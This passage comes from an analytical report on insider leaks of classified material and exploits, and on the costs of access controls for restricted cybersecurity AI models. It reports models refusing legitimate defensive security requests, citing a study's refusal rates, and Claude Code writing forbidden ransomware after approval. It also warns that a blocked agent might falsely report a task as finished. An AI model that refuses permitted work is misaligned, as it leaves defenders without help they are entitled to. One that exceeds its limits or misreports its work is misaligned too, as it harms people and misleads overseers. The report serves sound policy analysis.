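The fix dealt with only part of the problem, and Microsoft issued an emergency update on July 20. By then, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025), hackers had reportedly breached US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies. Microsoft blamed the attacks on groups linked to China.

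A leak from a partner would explain how the attackers knew about the flaw before the fix came out. They could also have found it independently or learned about it from someone connected to the contest. Comparing the old and fixed versions of SharePoint could explain some of the later attacks, but not those on July 7, when the fixed version wasn't out yet. Microsoft investigated but does not appear to have published a conclusion.

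Microsoft changed the program anyway. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the new limits apply to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these partners now get a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the flaw. An attacker who obtained the description would still have to write the exploit.

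The new rule applies whether or not any partner is proven to have leaked. A company can sincerely promise Microsoft secrecy and still face a legal order to tell its government, and more careful vetting can't remove that conflict. Sharing less with every partner in a country that can issue such orders reduces the damage from a leak Microsoft might never be able to trace.

### Six people who printed a report

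Logs worked best in the case of Reality Winner, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance at a US intelligence facility in Georgia. Garrick's *Criminal Complaint* (2017), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes the investigation. On May 9, 2017, Winner printed a four-day-old classified intelligence report, carried it out of the building and mailed it to The Intercept, a news outlet.

On May 30 the outlet contacted the agency that had written the report and gave it a copy to check. The pages appeared creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it. An audit of their desk computers found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. She admitted the leak to Garrick on June 3, 25 days after she printed the report and four days after the outlet contacted the agency.

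Winner's emails with the outlet were weak evidence on their own. According to an FBI search-warrant application, she had apparently asked for a podcast transcript. If 1% of honest employees had written to the outlet for similar reasons, a search of the whole workforce would have flagged many of them. The emails were useful because the print log had already narrowed the list to the six people who printed the report. At the same 1% rate, the chance that any of the other five had written to the outlet would have been only about 5%.

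The method worked partly because Winner printed the report and the outlet showed the agency a copy. If she had photographed her screen instead, she would not have been one of the six, and the agency would have had to start with everyone who had opened the report. Security researchers later noticed that the copy the outlet published contained nearly invisible yellow dots, which some color printers add to each page to record the printer's serial number and the time. Garrick's statement doesn't mention the dots, so they may have played no part in finding her.

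Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

### Access that nobody questioned

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with a Top Secret clearance, took far more than the one report Winner took. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review put the total at 1.5 million documents, though Snowden's supporters dispute much of the review, and he gave journalists far fewer. According to the committee, he began downloading documents in bulk in July 2012. The first newspaper story based on them appeared about 11 months later, in June 2013.

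Snowden had been a system administrator, so his job gave him a reason to move large numbers of files. The committee found that he used automated tools to collect documents and searched colleagues' network drives. The agency's main failure was letting one person copy so much without a second person's approval, and its monitoring did not stop him in time.

Snowden may also have used a colleague's login. In a 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said that a civilian employee had typed his password at Snowden's computer without knowing that Snowden could capture it. The employee later resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. If the memo is right, Snowden got around the agency's checks on each person's access because a colleague wanted to be helpful.

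Snowden revealed his name four days after the first story, so investigators did not have to identify him. Prosecutors charged him with espionage offenses and theft of government property, but he was already in Hong Kong and then went to Russia, so no court has tried him. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records, which he had exposed, was unlawful. The threat of punishment did not stop Snowden, who had expected to lose his career and possibly his freedom.

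Jack Teixeira's colleagues had a better chance to stop him. He was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. In about January 2022, he began sharing classified information with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he took documents home and photographed them.

According to court filings, colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence material in September 2022. In October, a supervisor told him to stop looking deeply into intelligence after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing. In January 2023, a colleague saw him viewing material unrelated to his job. An Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, concluded that some members of his unit knew enough to report him to security officials and deliberately didn't. The inspector general thought that reporting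 him would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

The unit also had no system for monitoring what people printed, so checking who had printed a document, which narrowed the search for Winner, would not have worked as well. The government had records of Teixeira's searches and the documents he had opened, but these were useful mainly after the photographs had spread online in April 2023. The FBI interviewed another Discord user, who described him, and got his name and address from Discord's billing records. Agents arrested him on April 13, about 15 months after he started leaking.

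Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received 15 years in prison. The Air Force disciplined 15 members of the Guard. The people sitting near him noticed more than any detector did, but they lacked either the will or a clear duty to tell someone who could act.

### A manager who oversaw the inquiry into his own leak

Of the leaks in this section, Peter Williams's involved the material most similar to what a restricted AI model can write. Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* reports that he stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies.

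Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero. According to Apostol's *Trenchant Boss Sold Advanced Cyber Tools that Could Compromise Millions of Computers*, prosecutors put the price at more than $1.3 million, or roughly $160,000 per component if there were eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reported that Williams admitted his thefts cost his employer $35 million. That is about 27 times what he was paid. He also earned money by giving the buyer technical support, which no safeguard on a file could have caught.

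According to court documents, the network required more than one form of login. Williams, who had the highest level of access, copied the tools to a portable drive. His access let him see the network's activity and logs, which was a weakness because those records might have incriminated him.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that an outside broker had one of its products. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the company put Williams in charge of the investigation, which ended with one of his subordinates losing his job. According to SecurityWeek, the subordinate developed iPhone exploits, but Williams reportedly blamed him for leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. If the company separated its tools by platform, checking who had access to the Chrome exploits should have cast doubt on the accusation.

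Williams kept selling after he knew the FBI was investigating. According to court documents, he confessed in August 2025, when agents confronted him with evidence. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and property including a house.

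The public outcome confirms Williams's guilt, but he did not confess until ten months after the leak was discovered. An investigator who did not report to him might have identified him sooner and would have had less reason to blame Williams's subordinate.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In October 2026, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of secretly recording meetings at the company (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He was an employee, not a customer in OpenAI's cyber program, and no court has found him guilty.

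Around September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. The room had no camera, but footage from nearby showed Alfozan, who wasn't authorized to use the room, close to it on several dates.

OpenAI then installed a camera. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the camera recorded Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him on October 9. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

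The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors have since described a longer operation. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that investigators found dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts, and that many may contain trade secrets. If prosecutors are right, OpenAI found one recorder within two days but missed earlier recordings.

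Prosecutors also point to Alfozan's contacts with Saudi officials, but they have not charged him with spying. When Judge Alex Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24, he said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported. The government answered that its investigation was unfinished. Prosecutors have asked a judge to return him to custody, and a hearing is set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

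If the allegations are true, the recorder bypassed every control on the company's computers, because it captured executives talking in a room.

### The cases compared

The times in the table run from when the leaker is first known to have taken the material to when the leaker was identified, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Case | What left | What failed | What exposed the leaker | Time | How well established |
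|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou DPTech, 2012 | Details of a Windows flaw | Partner's promise of secrecy | Not disclosed; markers pointed to Microsoft's copy | 7 weeks from publication to removal | Microsoft's finding |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Possibly details of a flaw | Possibly a partner's promise of secrecy | Nobody identified | Unknown | Suspected |
| Winner | One classified report | Controls on printing and removing paper | Print log, then emails | 25 days | Guilty plea |
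| Snowden | Up to 1.5 million documents, by a disputed estimate | Limits on an administrator's access | He named himself | About 11 months | He admits the leak; no trial |
| Teixeira | Classified text and photographs | Supervision and reporting by colleagues | Public spread, a witness and billing records | About 15 months | Guilty plea |
| Williams | At least eight exploit components | Limits on a manager's access; independence of the inquiry | FBI investigation after a product surfaced | About 3 years | Guilty plea |
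| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Allegedly, recordings of meetings | Physical security | A search of the room and camera footage | About a week after installation | Alleged |

In five of the seven cases, the search for a leaker began only after something surfaced outside the organization. Winner's logs helped because the news outlet had already shown the agency what to search for. The SharePoint attacks were also visible, but they showed only that somebody knew about the flaw. OpenAI found its recorder on the premises. Snowden's agency may have begun to worry when he did not return from leave, but the public learned of the leak from the newspapers.

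### Leaks that leave no record

These cases can show how safeguards fail, but not how often, because the table can't include leaks that nobody noticed or that an employer dealt with quietly.

The missing cases probably differ from the known ones. Suppose that 30 people leak to journalists and 70 sell secrets privately, and that investigators identify 90% of the first group, because newspapers publish what they receive, but only 10% of the second. The record would then contain 27 journalists' sources and seven sellers, so sellers would be about a fifth of known leakers despite being 70% of all leakers. Of the people in the table who admitted leaking, only Williams sold what he took, but this may be mainly because sellers are less likely to be caught.

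The times are also likely to be too short on average, because they cover only people who have been caught. Investigators caught Williams after three years, but anyone who started in the same year and is still selling is missing from the data and would have a longer time than his.

Successful deterrence is just as hard to see. If the threat of prison stopped 50 people from leaking and failed to stop five, court records would show only the five. Williams's 87-month sentence therefore doesn't show that penalties fail to deter leaks, nor does the small number of prosecutions show that they work well. To measure deterrence, a developer would need a comparison, such as leak rates before and after a rule change, but leaks are too rare and too well hidden for most organizations to make one.

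### What carries over to AI programs

The Trenchant case applies most directly because the leaker himself received the alert about his leak. The same could happen at a small testing firm where one person both uses the model and handles security alerts. A developer that asks a customer to investigate a leak should therefore require an investigator who had no access to the leaked output and doesn't report to anyone who did.

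A developer could also investigate a leak the way Winner was found, by listing the accounts that received the leaked output and then looking for a second kind of evidence. The list may be shorter than it would be for a MAPP leak, because a model usually writes a particular exploit for one customer, whereas every MAPP partner might receive details of the same flaw. But the intelligence agency could search its employees' desk computers, and an AI developer has no right to search a bank's, so the second kind of evidence would have to come from the bank or the police.

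Teixeira's case suggests that customers should give analysts a way to report a colleague without going through their own supervisor. A coworker might notice an analyst taking notes by hand, which a developer can't detect from its servers.

Bulk theft like Snowden's is harder in a restricted-access program. Snowden could open documents that thousands of other people had written, but an analyst at a bank that uses the model can't browse what it wrote for other customers. The bank's own collection of findings is more exposed, because an administrator could copy months of reports from the bank's ticket system without sending the model a request.

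The lessons from MAPP apply to anything a developer sends to all its partners, such as a briefing about a new model or an unfixed flaw. If every partner gets an identical copy, a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. Microsoft may have faced this problem in 2012, and a canary trap could solve it by giving each partner a slightly different copy. A developer can also use access tiers to give less to customers whose governments could demand the material, which is roughly what Microsoft's 2025 limits do.

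The legal position is less similar. Prosecutors could charge Winner, Snowden and Teixeira under laws that protect national defense information, but most of what a bank's analyst gets from a model would not qualify. Williams's case is a closer parallel, because prosecutors treated the exploits as his employer's trade secrets. An analyst who sold an exploit belonging to his bank might face the same charge, but it would be much harder to bring against one who only told a friend which function to look at.

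## What the safeguards cost legitimate defenders

Checks meant to stop leakers also apply to honest defenders, who have to wait for approval, fill in forms and buy equipment. They may also have to let the developer keep records of their work, and they lose time when a safeguard interrupts them. Some can't get access at all.

### Waiting for approval

As of December 2026, Anthropic publishes a target time for most kinds of review. OpenAI describes the steps an organization goes through but not how long they take.

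| Application | Published target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | None |
| Anthropic, permission to serve clients | About one week |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue or Red | None |

Anthropic does not state how late Red Team reviews are running. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier receive it in the meantime, so a testing firm can at least analyze malware while it waits for permission to develop exploits. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider get Mythos models about five business days after approval. A firm that tests clients' systems also needs separate permission to serve them, so it could wait three weeks or more if the reviews run one after the other.

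Decisions used to come faster. In July, when the program had one level and did not include Mythos, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. The software security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described an approval that took 3 hours and 27 minutes that spring. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the penetration tester Graham Helton (2026) reported waiting a few days in April, but thought the verification "wasn't exactly robust."

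Today's Red Team applicants therefore wait longer, but they go through stricter checks and get stronger models. For part of the wait, applications just sit unread in a queue, and that delay doesn't help identify dishonest applicants.

### Forms and equipment

Paperwork burdens small organizations most because it takes about as long for a few users as for many. If a Red Team application took ten hours of staff time, a company with 75 approved users would spend eight minutes per user, while the eight-person testing firm would spend 75 minutes per person.

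Mistakes add to the delay, because Anthropic's applicants can't edit or cancel a form after sending it, and those it rejects must wait seven days to reapply. A company with several Claude organizations needs an application for each one, and a security firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells.

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key, and OpenAI doesn't accept every model of key. Someone who loses their keys can start recovering the account with a saved recovery code, but then has to wait 48 hours. Without the code, they may never get the account back.

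Organizations with Daybreak Red must set up single sign-on. By default, they can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from approved IP addresses. A bank probably already has single sign-on and fixed IP addresses, but a small firm whose testers work from home might have to set them up.

### False blocks on the public models

A false block occurs when a safeguard refuses or interrupts legitimate work. Developers cause many false blocks on purpose. In July, Anthropic said it meant Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing and exploit development, among other security requests. It recognized both as everyday professional work but couldn't safely allow them without knowing who was asking. It meant to allow benign tasks such as incident response and log analysis.

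Anthropic put low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, between these groups. It did not consider such requests highly concerning but still blocked "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin against dangerous requests that look similar. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

Security researchers complained immediately. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Helton had run into an earlier version of the safeguards after asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code.

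Anthropic expected Fable's safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That average covers all users and topics, so the rate for security teams could be much higher. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the safeguards triggered in all of them, the average could still be below 5%.

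The blocks have since become less frequent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. But Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

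Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of legitimate security requests that its current models refuse. The most detailed evidence is in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which examines 2,390 prompts from a US competition where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that left out the useful details as refusals.

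| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the rates don't describe today's products. The rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. FORTRESS, an earlier benchmark from 2025, also measured refusals of harmless requests, but Campbell and colleagues believe theirs was the first such data set from a real defensive event.

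The paper reports that the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. It describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the percentages suggest that the whole data set was just divided by vocabulary. Students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things, which would explain part of the gap.

The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim of authorization from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse more requests that include such claims because attackers make them too. Honest defenders therefore can't solve the problem by saying in the prompt that they have permission, which is a good argument for checking their identity outside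 the conversation.

### Blocks that continue after approval

The newsletter AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to help analyze a computer worm that looks for the login tokens of AI coding tools, including Claude Code itself. Claude refused. Anthropic approved the newsletter's writer that afternoon, and Claude then answered essentially the same question in detail. The comparison isn't exact, because the writer reconstructed the question from memory. The writer still concluded that the original block had been "the right call."

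Approval doesn't remove every false block. Anthropic warns members of all three tiers that they may still run into blocks on work their tier allows. In a September approval email that Fintable (2026) published, it invited members to report suspected false positives through a form. OpenAI warns that some safeguards can still apply with Daybreak Red.

Other blocks come from the limits of an access tier. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but generally not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red. In OpenAI's August test, Blue access also made almost no difference to advanced requests. OpenAI doesn't intend Blue for most advanced work, so not all of these refusals are mistakes, but a tester with permission to attack a system still can't get the help she needs.

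Some apparent refusals are setup problems. Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it before a user can turn it on. For many accounts, Anthropic's approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a workspace or role. An analyst who doesn't know this may spend an hour rephrasing a request when an administrator only needs to change a setting.

Neither company appears to have published how often its safeguards wrongly block approved users. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether approval removes most of the interruptions or only the most obvious ones. Approval can also loosen the safeguards too much. Helton reported that after approval, Claude Code wrote ransomware, which the program expressly forbids.

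### Who bears the most

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. Under Anthropic's Defense Access, an independent researcher can confirm that a flaw is real but can't use the model to develop a full exploit. OpenAI normally doesn't give the same researcher reduced refusals on its newest general models. Employees can't always apply to OpenAI as individuals, because it requires a security setting that isn't available on employer-managed accounts.

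Individuals also have little recourse when a check goes wrong. In the forum thread *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant who passed the identity check but failed OpenAI's verification was told that the program did not support retries or appeals. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, even to well-qualified applicants.

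A consultant who works alone can't meet Anthropic's two-tester minimum for small firms seeking Red Team Access, even if she has 20 years of experience. She could qualify through a recent CVE credit in her firm's name, but many testers work under confidentiality agreements and may have nothing public to show.

Open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, but many are volunteers who would have to spend their own money and free time on it. Meanwhile, companies with better tools send them more reports than they can handle. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers. The company planned to begin with a few larger grants, so most maintainers probably won't benefit soon.

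Organizations that can't let a developer keep their prompts may have to choose between access and confidentiality. *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page from the coding tool company Cursor, warns that Cursor can't honor customers' zero data retention or privacy settings when they use Claude models through Anthropic's program. The restriction applies only to those models, so a company can keep its work with other models private.

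The burden is lighter for customers who already have zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible program members can keep zero retention for that model until the customer-held log system is available. On Amazon Bedrock, organizations without a retention exemption currently can't join the program, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of flagged exchanges that Anthropic normally requires.

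Getting an exemption from data retention can be slow. In the OpenAI forum thread *Zero Data Retention (ZDR) request*, a business customer advised others to allow two to six weeks or more and said the delay had pushed their own team toward Anthropic. This is one customer's account and doesn't concern the cyber program, but OpenAI's cyber customers also have to request zero data retention separately.

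### Two hours a week or twenty late findings

Suppose a security team makes 400 requests a week and the safeguards falsely block 5% of them, or 20 requests. If someone spends six minutes rephrasing each blocked request or trying it on another model, the team loses two hours a week. At the 12.2% rate that Campbell and colleagues measured on older models, it would lose almost five hours.

Suppose the same team could validate ten findings a week with a restricted model, but has to wait two weeks for approval. It will be 20 findings behind when it gets access, and unless it can then validate more than ten a week, every later finding will also be two weeks late.

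The wait probably does more damage than the false blocks. If the team has five people who each work 40 hours a week, losing two hours each week takes 1% of its time, or about a tenth of a finding. At that rate, false blocks would take nearly four years to delay 20 findings. The lost hours mainly hurt the team itself, whereas a late finding may leave a flaw open in software that thousands of other people use.

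The comparison could change if the team can validate some findings by hand or with a public model while it waits. Early validation also helps less if the software's maintainers have a long backlog, because the fix might come out on the same day anyway.

A false block can also do far more harm than a six-minute delay. During an attack, a team may not have time to rephrase its questions. An AI agent working overnight may have nobody to help it when a safeguard stops it. If a job takes 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of a false block, the agent has a 36% chance of finishing without one. Campbell and colleagues warn that a blocked agent might leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished.

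### Weighing leaks against delay

A safeguard is worthwhile if the leaks it prevents would do more harm than the delays it causes to defensive work. Suppose a two-week review keeps out one applicant whose leaked exploits would have caused $20 million in damage. It also delays 1,000 honest teams with 20 findings each, so 20,000 flaws stay open two weeks longer.

| Share of the delayed flaws that attackers exploit in those two weeks | Extra attacks | Damage from delay, at $1 million per attack | Damage from the leak prevented |
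|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | $2 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 200 | 100 | $100 million | $20 million |

The review is clearly worthwhile in the first row and clearly harmful in the last. Neither developer appears to have published estimates of how often attackers exploit a flaw during such a delay or how many leakers its reviews keep out. The calculation also assumes that the full review was needed to stop the leaker. If a two-day check would have caught the same person, the other 12 days added no protection.

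The developers argue that without controls, they would have to give powerful models to fewer people. On its application form, OpenAI says collecting more information about applicants helps it offer riskier capabilities to "a broader community of defenders." In June, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber capabilities. A company can't know that many users personally, so it needs a way to check them.

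The expansion of Mythos access since April somewhat supports this argument. But competition and the release of stronger public models may also have contributed to the expansion, so it's hard to say how much of it the checks made possible.

Critics respond that attackers don't apply for permission. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can use models without such safeguards. Helton quotes Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the cloud company Vercel, who strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the group that broke into his company's systems in April.

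The June shutdown gave critics another reason to worry. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of the Amazon findings that led to it and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If she is right, the government cut defenders off from two models because one of them had helped with legitimate security work.

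The critics' argument is strongest where attackers already have a comparable model, because elsewhere removing the controls would help attackers as well as defenders. According to Anthropic's June forecast, rivals could be catching up with Mythos Preview about now. A two-week review would use up about 8% of a six-month head start, and a ten-week review 38%. The case for long reviews therefore weakens as public models catch up, unless the restricted models improve just as quickly.

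The critics have a better case against long queues than against identity checks and individual logins. Verifying an identity and registering a security key may take an honest user less than an hour, and both help investigators after a leak. Making that user wait an extra month in a queue gives investigators no more evidence.

### Reducing the burden while keeping leaks traceable

The simplest improvement would be to hire more reviewers. Developers could also give applicants more access while they wait. Anthropic already grants a lower tier of access during a Red Team review, and could also allow a few urgent tasks under closer monitoring, with every request still linked to a verified person.

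Many defenders don't need direct access to a restricted model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code and returns findings with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. A developer can offer such a product with lighter checks because a dishonest customer can do less with it, and the scan still leaves a record. The product wouldn't help a penetration tester who needs to write exploits, and a description of an unfixed flaw can still leak.

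Better filters could reduce false blocks without changing who gets access. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that broad topic bans restrict defenders too much and that attackers can evade them by disguising a request or splitting it up. They propose judging each request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm it could do, how technically complex it is, how much it helps defense, and how often legitimate users need it.

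Under this approach, a request to harden a server would score high on defensive benefit and frequency, and low on its contribution to an attack. A filter could then allow it even if it contained the word "exploit." Linder and colleagues deliberately ignore what users say about their intentions, but a developer could still set a more permissive threshold for accounts it has verified. That status doesn't depend on anything typed into the prompt.

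Open-source foundations could help maintainers with the paperwork and buy their security keys. A foundation usually knows who has contributed to its projects for years, so it could vouch for 50 maintainers in one application. Each maintainer should still have a separate login, because a shared account would save a little more work but make a leak much harder to trace.

Developers could also set a deadline for answering reports of false blocks and publish how often they wrongly block approved users. A team that got an answer within an hour could continue its work the same day. Answering faster wouldn't require erasing evidence, because the developer could keep the disputed request in its log or ask a customer that holds its own logs to share only that exchange.
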